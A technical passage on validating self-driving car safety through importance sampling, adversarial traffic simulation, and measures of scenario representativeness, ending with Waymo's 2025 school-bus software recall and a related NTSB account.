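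Here $s_k$ is the position and speed of every road user at step $k$, and $u_k$ is what the other road users do next. Suppose a driver cuts in and then brakes hard. Cutting in has a probability of 0.01 in ordinary traffic and 0.5 in the test, and braking hard then has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4. The ratios are 0.02 and 0.05, which multiply to give the run a weight of 0.001. Steps at which the other road users follow the naturalistic distribution have a ratio of 1, so they don't change the weight. The driving system's own decisions don't appear in the formula because the same software drives in both cases. The tester can therefore treat the system as a black box.

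The method works only if every crash that is possible in ordinary traffic remains possible in the test. In the crosswalk example, making the pedestrian step out in all 1,000 runs would produce about 20 crashes with a weight of 0.0001 each, and again an estimate of 2 per million. But suppose the car also brakes for shadows when nobody steps out, and a following car runs into it in 1 of every million approaches. The true rate is then about 3 per million. The test would miss the second kind of crash because the pedestrian steps out in every run, and weighting can't correct for crashes that never occur in the test.

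### How many runs are enough

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) shows that the rule behind Kalra and Paddock's 96 failures also applies to ordinary sampling in a simulator. Much of the later research uses a looser standard and stops when the estimate is within 30 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, that takes $(1.645/0.30)^2 \approx 30$ crashes. In the original crosswalk example, with 2 crashes per million runs, 30 crashes take about 15 million ordinary runs. With a step-out in half the runs, 1 run in 100 ends in a crash and all the crashes have the same weight, so about 3,000 runs are enough.

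A tester who wants to compare the result with human crash rates must count unavoidable crashes, because the human rates include them. The validity filters described earlier help engineers choose what to fix, but applying them here would produce a rate of avoidable crashes only.

### From one cut-in to a stretch of motorway

Zhao and colleagues applied importance sampling to cars that cut in ahead of the ego vehicle. They took 403,581 lane changes recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing. They described each lane change by the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision as that car crossed the lane line. They fitted probability distributions to these values, then skewed the distributions towards short gaps and short times to collision.

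They modelled the inverse of the time to collision as an exponential distribution with mean $\lambda$. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.1 per second and the car crashes whenever the time to collision is under one second, it crashes in $e^{-10}$ of ordinary cut-ins, or about 1 in 22,000. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 per second in the test increases the crash rate to 37 per cent. A test crash with a time to collision of exactly one second then counts as 0.0012 of a crash, and one with two-thirds of a second as only 0.000014, because raising $\lambda$ increases the frequency of the most extreme cases the most.

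Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to decide how far to stretch the curves. Chang and colleagues used a similar search to find failures. When the search is used to estimate a rate, it weights each dangerous scenario by its likelihood ratio before shifting the test distribution, so the distribution moves towards dangerous situations that are also fairly likely. Zhao and colleagues report that 1,000 miles of such tests contained as many challenging encounters as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. Their scenarios were short and involved one other car, which kept a constant speed.

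O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, ran a much larger test, simulating about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars. The simulator supplied the driving system with camera images and lidar data. Neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers controlled the other cars. The adversary could change those cars' starting positions and speeds, and 404 numbers inside the network that controlled them. The adversary learned to box in the ego vehicle and made the cars behind the ego vehicle 20 per cent faster.

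This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, a much smaller gain than Zhao and colleagues reported. The likelihood ratios became numerically unstable because there were so many numbers to change, so O'Kelly and colleagues had to limit how far the test could depart from ordinary traffic.

The gain also left out the runs used for training. In the experiment with a lidar-based driving system, the cross-entropy search used 500,000 runs before the 100,000 that produced the estimate. For the rarest events, that estimate had a standard error of 8.9 per million. Ordinary sampling with all 600,000 runs would have reduced it to about 4.5, so the search gave a less precise estimate for the same number of runs. The search did better with a camera-based system. After 20,000 training runs, 50,000 tests gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 for 50,000 ordinary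 runs.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extended the cross-entropy method to adversaries that make a sequence of decisions during a run.

### Changing only the moments that matter

Importance sampling gets worse as the adversary changes more decisions, because each one adds another ratio to the product. Feng and colleagues describe the problem with a known lower limit on the variance of the estimate:

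$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P^2} \ge e^{D} - 1$$

$D$ measures how far the test distribution is from the ideal one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of changed decisions. If each changed decision adds 0.01 to $D$, the limit is 1.7 with 100 changed decisions and about 22,000 with 1,000. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the limit, so ten times as many changed decisions would require about 13,000 times as many runs.

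Feng and colleagues avoided this by leaving most of the traffic alone. They point out that about 91.5 per cent of deaths in American road crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles. Their naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, NADE for short, therefore changes the behaviour of at most one vehicle at a time. At each step it does the following:

1. For each nearby vehicle, look up how probable every possible manoeuvre is in recorded driving.
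2. Multiply that probability by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the ego vehicle. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality, $V(u)$.
3. Add up the criticality of each vehicle's manoeuvres and select the vehicle with the highest total, $C$. If every total is zero, all the vehicles drive naturally.
4. Choose the selected vehicle's manoeuvre from the distribution below, and let all the others drive naturally.

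$$q(u) = \varepsilon\, p(u) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u)}{C}$$

The first term keeps every ordinary manoeuvre possible, which the strict condition requires. The second gives more weight to manoeuvres that are both dangerous and reasonably common. The table shows an invented example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Manoeuvre | Probability in ordinary traffic | Estimated chance of a crash | Criticality | Probability in the test | Weight |
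|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.334 | 0.003 |
| Brake hard | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.172 | 0.058 |
| Anything else | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2 |

No single decision can have a weight above $1/\varepsilon$, which is 2 here. The product of the weights can still grow if a run has many such decisions, but they were rare. For one of the two driving models tested, the method changed 6.5 of about 381 nearby manoeuvres per mile, or fewer than two per 400-metre run.

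The ordinary traffic came from a large set of motorway recordings from Michigan. Estimating the first driving model's crash rate to within 30 per cent took 44 million ordinary tests or 87,400 in NADE, a speed-up of about 500. The second model took 141 million or 23,200, a speed-up of about 6,000. These figures are best read as orders of magnitude, since the average for the second model ranged from 2,270 to 9,400 tests in repeated trials with different values of $\varepsilon$.

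### Dense reinforcement learning

NADE's mixing formula uses the same $\varepsilon$ in every situation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability, at each critical moment, that the selected vehicle makes its adversarial manoeuvre. This probability can range from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent.

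Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because crashes are rare. After each run, the learner adjusts the probability of every action according to how the run ended, even though at most moments nothing the other vehicles do can affect the chance of a crash. If a lorry changes lanes 300 metres behind the ego vehicle in a run that ends in a crash, the learner adjusts the probability of that lane change too, although it had nothing to do with the crash. The noise from these adjustments overwhelms the few useful signals.

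Dense reinforcement learning removes uncritical states from the training data. These are states in which no action available to the other vehicles would change the expected outcome. The software then joins the remaining critical states as if they were consecutive. In practice, it identifies critical states approximately, by estimating whether a crash could happen within about a second. Feng and colleagues proved that removing the uncritical states does not change the average direction of learning. With an extra assumption that is reasonable early in training, it also reduces the variance roughly in proportion to the share of steps removed.

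The researchers first tested the method on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points for every crash. The method discarded 80.5 per cent of the runs entirely and 99.3 per cent of all time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, but the same algorithm made no progress when it trained on all the data.

### A reward based on variance

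Paying the adversary for every crash would give it no reason to make the estimated rate precise. Feng and colleagues instead derived the reward from the variance of the estimate,

$$\sigma_q^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\mathbb{1}\{\text{crash}\}\, W^2\right] - P^2$$

where $W$ is the run's likelihood ratio. The true rate $P$ is fixed, so the adversary can reduce the variance only by reducing the first term. The reward for a run is

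$$r = -\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{crash}\}\; W_{\text{target}}\; W_{\text{behaviour}}$$

The adversary scores zero for a run without a crash and receives a penalty for a run with one. The penalty grows with the crash's weight, which is large if the crash is fairly common in ordinary traffic but rare in the test. The adversary can reduce the penalty by producing such crashes more often, because that lowers their weight.

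Training involves two policies, so there are two weights. The target policy is the one the network is learning, and the behaviour policy drives the vehicles while it learns. In many forms of reinforcement learning they are the same, so the learner trains on data from its own decisions. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the crash rate estimated from the adversary's tests was too low, even though the adversary seemed to be improving, causing more and more crashes during training.

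Suppose, for example, that two kinds of crash each occur once in a million ordinary runs. The adversary currently produces the first in 1 of every 100 runs and the second in 1 of every 10 million, so their weights are 0.0001 and 10. In 100,000 training runs, it will cause about 1,000 crashes of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The learner therefore never receives the heavy penalty for the second kind, and nothing in training pushes it to make that crash more common. Training may even make the crash rarer, because the penalty is so large the few times it does occur. The finished test then gives an estimate of about 1 crash per million runs, when the true rate is 2.

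Feng and colleagues fixed this by keeping the behaviour policy unchanged throughout training. At each critical moment, the selected vehicle has a 1 per cent chance of making the adversarial manoeuvre and otherwise behaves naturally. Crashes that the target policy missed therefore kept appearing in the data, and the estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling.

### The speed-ups of 2023

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent. The speed-ups for the two track tests follow from the numbers of runs.

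| Setting | Ordinary tests | Tests with the trained adversary | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 400 metres | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

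On the two-lane highway, the raw crash rate with the adversary was 0.00321 per test, while the true rate in the simulated traffic was 0.000000158. To correct for this difference, each crash in the adversarial tests counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. At the illustrative 1.8 cents per run used earlier, the ordinary tests would cost about $3.4 million and the adversarial ones about $1,600.

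The 91,000 tests would contain about 290 crashes. If the crashes had been weighted equally, 30 would have been enough, so the uneven weights made the test about ten times longer. The speed-up was also smaller for 25-kilometre trips than for 400-metre ones, probably because a longer trip involves multiplying more ratios together.

These counts cover only the final tests, not the simulation used to train the adversary, which ran on 500 processor cores. But a developer can use one trained adversary to test several driving systems. The adversary trained against the first driving model also sped up testing of a second by a factor of about 1,000, without retraining.

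The track tests used a real Lincoln car running Autoware on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual vehicles as in the Mcity method described earlier, a setup Feng and colleagues call augmented reality. The tests would have taken about 10,000 laps with the detailed traffic model, so the team switched to a simplified one. The very small numbers of runs, 156 and 117, are therefore not comparable with those in the highway simulations. The tests show that the method works with a physical car, but the crash rates apply only to the simplified traffic.

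Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that they have the same average as estimates from ordinary sampling in the same simulated traffic. If simulated drivers cut in less often than real ones, both methods will converge on the same wrong rate. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) objects that rare-event methods often rely on simplified random models, which can make the traffic less realistic.

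Even agreement with the traffic model is hard to check precisely. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary tests on the two-lane highway for comparison. At the true crash rate, these tests would produce only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate they give is uncertain by more than a quarter in either direction.

### When one crash outweighs all the others

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in nearly every test. In the crosswalk test with a step-out in half of the 1,000 runs, a rear-end crash after braking for a shadow is still possible, so the strict condition holds and estimates from many repeated tests would average the correct 3 per million. But each run without a step-out has only a one-in-a-million chance of such a crash. About 1,999 of every 2,000 tests will therefore contain none and will typically give an estimate of about 2 per million.

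The remaining test will contain one such crash, with a weight of $0.9999/0.5$, or about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a step-out crash. That single crash raises the estimate to about 2,000 per million. A tester who gets the usual result has no warning that anything is missing, because the margin of error is calculated from the crashes that occurred, which all have the same small weight.

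This kind of error arises when the adversary's estimate of danger is wrong. NADE estimates the chance of a crash using a stand-in for the driving system, since the real one is a black box. The stand-in combines a car-following formula with a lane-changing rule. If the stand-in would handle a manoeuvre safely and the real system would not, NADE leaves that manoeuvre as rare as it is in ordinary traffic. The resulting crash can still occur in the test, but it almost never does.

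Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, showed the problem in a scenario where the car under test overtakes two others, one of which may also pull out to overtake. They built the adversary from a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the car under test. The estimated crash rate did not converge to the rate found by ordinary sampling, because the adversarial tests left out situations that only a less cautious car would fail to handle.

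Their remedy, called AdaTE, uses three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. Mixing them equally was enough to make the estimates agree with ordinary sampling for all three cars they tested. An equal mixture wastes runs, however, because some of them target weaknesses that the car doesn't have. AdaTE therefore adjusts the mixture in a preliminary round of tests:

1. Start the simulation from states that at least one stand-in considers dangerous.
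2. Choose actions for the other vehicles that are reasonably common in traffic and for which the current mixture predicts the car's crash risk badly, or which the search has seldom tried.
3. Update the estimated crash risk for those actions from what the car does.
4. Find the mixture of stand-ins that best fits the estimates so far, and repeat until it stops changing.

For a car identical to the first stand-in, AdaTE gave that stand-in 95 per cent of the weight, close to the correct 100 per cent. The preliminary round took between 35,000 and 49,000 tests.

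| Car under test | Ordinary tests | Equal mixture | Adapted mixture | Speed-up after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million | 44 |
| Second | 70 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million | 46 |
| Third | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million | 43 |

Adapting the mixture saved 22 to 38 per cent of the tests, far more than the preliminary round used. But a speed-up of about 45 is modest compared with 500 to 6,000 for NADE in motorway traffic. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ, but it suggests that published speed-ups depend heavily on how well the stand-in matches the car. AdaTE also can't help when the real car fails in a situation that all three stand-ins would handle. As its title indicates, *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) also deals with adapting stand-ins.

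### An outside test of an open-source system

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety test that an independent body could run, with NADE as one part. The simulated human drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often they do so until the mix of crashes resembled the one in police statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan crash data.

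In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test on Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware. The software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban route over about 936 hours. Its estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the software the true positions of all other vehicles, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

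Importance sampling mattered less here than it would for a safer system. This system crashed once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. Producing that many crashes with a system as safe as a human driver would take 10 million miles.

The adversarial traffic also exposed faults that nobody had specified in advance. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light, because the software ignored traffic lights when predicting what other vehicles would do.

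Liu and colleagues also ran a set of fixed tests that resembles a driving exam. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 parts. In the part where a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, 79 per cent of the cases ended in a collision. They chose these cases to cover different levels of difficulty and did not weight them by how often they occur, so the 79 per cent is not an estimate of the system's crash rate on the road.

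*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based method to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found failures where ordinary sampling found none. The paper uses them to find and explain failures, but does not establish how often the truck would have them.

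## What makes a set of scenarios representative

One premise of the argument for simulation is that a simulated result counts only if the scenarios are representative. This can mean that the scenarios are plausible, so each could really happen in the operational design domain. It can also mean that they match real exposure, so each kind of scenario has the same weight in the result as in the traffic the vehicle will meet. An adversarial test matches real exposure only after the tester weights its results by likelihood ratios. A search for failures can concentrate on dangerous cases, but estimating a failure rate also requires enough coverage of the operational design domain, as Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*.

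### What one failure is worth

In the earlier crosswalk example, a pedestrian stepped out in 1 of every 10,000 approaches and the car hit them 2 per cent of the time, which gave 2 crashes per million approaches. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 figure came from quiet suburbs, but the cars will work in a district full of bars and bus stops, where people step out in 1 of every 1,000 approaches. The true rate is 20 crashes per million, so the estimate is a tenth of the true rate, however many approaches the tester simulates.

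If a car hits people because its planner ignores anyone outside its path, an engineer can learn that from a single crash and correct it. How often such crashes happen affects only how urgent the repair is. A valid failure in a plausible scenario is therefore informative, even if the scenario is rare.

The tester still has to decide how extreme a scenario can be before it becomes implausible. Liu and colleagues used recorded driving to set this limit for cut-ins. They calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each simulated cut-in and compared that with how hard people had braked in recorded ones. They classed a simulated cut-in as high-risk if it needed braking as hard as the hardest 1 per cent in the recordings, and excluded it if it needed harder braking than any recorded driver had managed.

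It takes more evidence to show that a driving system is safe than to show that it has a fault. If a system passes 10,000 plausible scenarios, those scenarios might represent nearly all the danger it will meet or only a small part of it, and we can't tell which from the number of passes.

### How wrong frequencies can reverse a ranking

Wrong frequencies can mislead a tester who only wants to know which of two systems is safer, even though both face the same simulated traffic. In the invented example below, System A handles cut-ins well and pedestrians badly, and System B does the opposite.

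| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash per step-out | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a crash per cut-in | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Crashes per million miles with 100 step-outs and 1,000 cut-ins | 3 | 4.5 |
| Crashes per million miles with 1,000 step-outs and 1,000 cut-ins | 21 | 9 |

A tester who assumes 100 step-outs per million miles will find that System A has a third fewer crashes than the other system, but if the true rate is 1,000, it has more than twice as many. The ranking changes at 200, so a twofold error in the rate is enough to make the systems look equal.

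The top two rows don't depend on how often people step out or cut in. If a developer published those numbers, each city could apply its own frequencies, which it can't do with a single crash rate.

### Counting what happens on real roads

Testers mostly estimate how often scenarios occur from recorded driving, so they need categories to sort the recordings into. A common scheme, which German research projects did much to develop, describes a scenario in six layers: the road and its signs, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, weather and light, and digital information such as messages from traffic lights. Keeping the layers separate makes gaps easier to find. For example, if the recordings contain no roadworks, the layer for temporary changes will be nearly empty, even if there are many cars and pedestrians in the layer for moving road users.

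Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, turn such counts into a measure. They separate the conditions a system is designed for from those it will actually meet, and count only conditions that belong to both. Snow would not count for a robotaxi that can drive in snow but works only in Phoenix. Their simplified example has five factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed) with two values each, which gives 32 categories. The total variation distance then compares the test scenarios with real driving:

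$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \lvert \pi_k - \theta_k \rvert$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of test scenarios in category $k$ and $\theta_k$ the share of real driving. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. If the only categories are day and night, and half the test scenarios but only a fifth of real driving take place at night, the distance is 0.3.

The real shares are estimates too, and poor ones if there are few recordings. Suppose 2 of 50 recorded trips took place in the city on a rainy night. Beforehand the tester had guessed 10 per cent, and is willing to treat that guess as worth anything from 5 to 50 trips of evidence. With the guess worth $n_0$ trips, the combined estimate is

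$$\frac{0.1\,n_0 + 2}{n_0 + 50}$$

which lies between 4.5 and 7 per cent. With 200 such trips out of 5,000, the range narrows to between 4.0 and 4.1 per cent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues carry ranges like these through the calculation, so the distance comes out as a range as well. A wide one tells the tester to collect more data.

Even when the distance is very small, though, the error in the crash rate can be large. In the crosswalk example, the assumed share of approaches with a step-out was 0.0001 and the true share was 0.001. The total variation distance between them is only 0.0009, yet the crash rate is wrong by a factor of ten. The distance is small because nearly all driving is uneventful, and the two distributions closely agree on that part. Testers therefore have to compare the dangerous events separately.

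The recordings also have to be typical of the places where the vehicle will drive. Feng and colleagues reason that test results in their simulated traffic can represent real-world safety because the traffic comes entirely from recorded driving. Their reasoning applies only to roads and drivers like those recorded. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a check from earlier work, which is to compare the recordings with outside sources such as maps, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases.

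### How closely simulated traffic matches real traffic

A set of scenarios is representative only if its simulated road users behave like real ones, however many conditions it covers. If simulated cars keep larger distances than real ones, a driver who doesn't give way at a roundabout will usually enter without hitting anyone, and a driving system tested there will look safer than it is.

Yan, Zou and colleagues, in *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, use this example and then report an unusually thorough comparison. They simulated a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors had recorded the position of every vehicle 2.5 times a second. A neural network learned from the recordings how drivers respond to each other. The researchers then compared about 100 hours of simulated traffic with the real thing on several measures:

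- the speed of vehicles in the roundabout
- the distances between vehicles
- how far away the nearest circulating vehicle was, and how fast it was going, when a driver gave way to it
- near misses, measured by distances under 10 metres and by the time between one vehicle leaving a small patch of road and another entering it.

The simulated distributions closely followed the recorded ones. For giving way, they were much closer to the recordings than those from SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator that relies on hand-written rules.

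Yan and colleagues used about 15,000 simulated hours to compare crashes. The simulated vehicles had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types and severities was also similar to that in five years of police reports.

The match in crash rate and crash types shows mainly that the researchers' tuning worked. The neural network can produce far too many crashes because its training data contain so few, so the researchers added software that detects when two vehicles are about to collide. The software lets the crash happen with a set probability and otherwise corrects the vehicles' paths. The researchers adjusted the probabilities until the crash rate and the mix of crash types fitted the real ones. The results for speeds, distances, giving way and near misses are more convincing because the researchers did not adjust the model to each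 of them in this way. These results still apply only to a roundabout the network had learned from.

Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with their simulated city streets. Their simulated human drivers crashed almost exactly as often as real drivers in Michigan, but the researchers had no real data for checking traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. If the traffic were too sparse and the simulated drivers too careless, the two errors could cancel out in the crash rate while the simulation still tested the driving system in the wrong situations.

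Simpler measures can miss such errors. *REARL* (2026) compares simulated and recorded motorway traffic by speed distribution, average spacing between vehicles, lane-change rate and time headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the follower's speed. Using several measures is sensible because an average alone is a poor guide to danger. Traffic in which every gap is 30 metres has the same average gap as traffic in which half the gaps are 5 metres and half are 55.

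Yan and colleagues point out that people may also drive differently around a self-driving car, a difference that cannot be observed in recordings of human traffic. If people learn that the car always gives way, for example, they may cut in front of it more often than we would expect from the recordings.

### What a set of scenarios leaves out

A test set can match real traffic well overall and still omit something important. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible in the operational design domain, and adds that exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical. Coverage differs from matching the frequencies of real traffic. A set with one scenario from each of the 32 categories would cover them all but would not show how common each one is. A million miles of ordinary traffic would have roughly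 the right frequencies and might not include a single flooded road.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures that de Gelder and colleagues developed. The first estimates how much of the operational design domain the recorded scenarios cover, and the second estimates how much of the recorded driving fits into the tester's catalogue of scenario categories. If 4 per cent of the recorded driving fits no category, the tester can examine it and extend the catalogue. Testers cannot use either measure to find a hazard that is missing from both the recordings and their description of the domain.

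A single overall score can hide a serious weakness. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* rates methods of generating scenarios on six dimensions, including road types, pedestrians and cyclists, and local traffic rules. It scores each dimension from 0.10 to 1.00 and multiplies the average by 100 to get the overall score. A method with top marks on five dimensions and the lowest mark for pedestrians and cyclists would still score 85 out of 100. Such a method might be acceptable for testing a motorway truck, but not for testing a taxi in a city centre.

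Comparing scenarios with crash records is a more practical way to judge how representative they are. The 14 driving tasks that Liu and colleagues tested involve types of crash that made up 63.3 per cent of all reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. The test leaves out the types that made up the other 36.7 per cent, and it may not cover every way the included types can happen.

### Billions of miles and no coverage criterion

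Joseph Sifakis raises a broader objection in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an October interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on proving automatically that systems meet their specifications, dismissed an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He argued that simulated miles mean nothing unless the company links them to real miles and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. His more fundamental point was that engineers need a coverage criterion, a way to show that their tests have included every possible dangerous situation. He said that conventional software has a mature theory of this kind but self-driving cars do not, so there is no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe.

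A mileage total doesn't show which conditions or situations were tested. A developer could simulate a billion miles on a dry, empty motorway, or by repeating the same crosswalk approach, and the total would be the same as for a billion miles of varied city traffic.

Sifakis has a professional interest in the subject. Since June 2026 he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet from about a hundred cars to 100,000 by 2030. He also rated China's rules and compliance tests above American companies' reliance on their own statistics. But his argument doesn't depend on who employs him, and it applies equally to CaoCao, which uses simulation alongside tests of real cars.

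His demand for a link to real miles is sound, and developers can meet it where they know how often the scenarios occur in real driving, because importance sampling can then convert simulated crashes into a crash rate per real mile. His demand for complete coverage is harder to meet, and even conventional software rarely meets it. The usual criteria for conventional software require tests to run every line or branch of the code, but a line that works for one input can fail for another. Waymo built up its crash record without a coverage criterion, but that evidence came only after release. For a system that has not yet carried passengers, a total of simulated miles is very weak evidence of safety without a description of what those miles contained.

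### The long tail of surprises

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that developers can ever collect all the situations that matter. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that repeatedly test-driving a car and fixing each failure may never make it safe enough, because there may be a vast number of dangerous events that are each extremely rare.

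In one hypothetical world, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and a car meets each once every 100,000 miles. In another, there are a million kinds, and a car meets each once every billion miles. In both, a car meets a surprise about once every 1,000 miles. In the first world, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week meets each kind about 40 times in its first week, so engineers soon know them all. In the second, a fleet that has driven 271 million miles, Waymo's total in June, has met about 237,000 of the million kinds. Even if engineers made the cars handle all of those perfectly, a new kind of surprise would still come up about every 1,300 miles. Most would be harmless, but nobody could list the harmful ones in advance.

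Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that a surprise can consist entirely of familiar things. When a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A layered catalogue could include stop signs, poles and pedestrians and still lack that combination.

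Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that even with a perfect simulator, testers would still have to find out which events to simulate. They accept that simulation spares testers the wait for known rare events, but argue that discovering the others takes as many miles of observation as it would without a simulator. They add that ordinary cars with human drivers can collect much of that data.

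Tech Brew (2026) quotes Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, on the difficulty of unexpected objects such as a disco ball in the street. Waymo acknowledges that nobody can find every rare case on the road and gives this as a reason to use simulation, which can produce some of these cases before a car meets them. It also uses an automated "Critic" to look for bad driving on the road and in simulation. A separate system on board the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that risks a collision.

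The onboard check is the best of these answers because it doesn't require engineers to have foreseen the situation. A car can avoid hitting a large object without identifying it as a disco ball. The check helps less when the right action depends on what the object means, as with the worker's stop sign, or when the sensors miss the object.

Waymo's record also limits how common dangerous surprises can be on the streets where it operates, because its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) argues that past performance does not prove safety for a far larger fleet or in new cities with different conditions. Koopman thinks developers need to catch enough rare cases, though not all of them, for the remaining risk to be acceptable, and that this could easily take another decade if it is possible at all.

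### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped or begun to stop for a school bus and then driven on too early. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had a feature meant to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it off to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

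Waymo released the software widely in mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and in October engineers investigated a rise in these cases and found the cause. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

Testing before release did not prevent the fault from reaching public roads, but the recall report does not describe those tests. They may have contained no school buses, or buses without the surrounding traffic that led the software to classify the car as being in the way. They may have included the relevant encounter too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. Or the simulated cars may have driven on too early without any automatic check counting it as a failure. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and the public evidence does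 not favour any of them.

How often a vehicle encounters a situation can change even when the streets stay the same. In much of the United States, the school year starts in August or early September, so traffic recorded in July would contain few school buses picking up children. A developer who matched the frequency of test scenarios to that traffic would give these encounters almost no weight just before they became daily.

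Waymo's recall over illegal school bus passing also shows why collisions are too narrow a definition of failure. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars break a law that protects children. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes that federal performance standards include exceptional situations. Manufacturers would have to identify cases where normal driving rules conflict with emergency directions or temporary conditions, and demonstrate what the car does in each.

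The problem continued after the correction. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, including five after Waymo wrote to reassure the district about software updates on 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. Education Week (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025.

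An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The investigation was still open when the account appeared in March.

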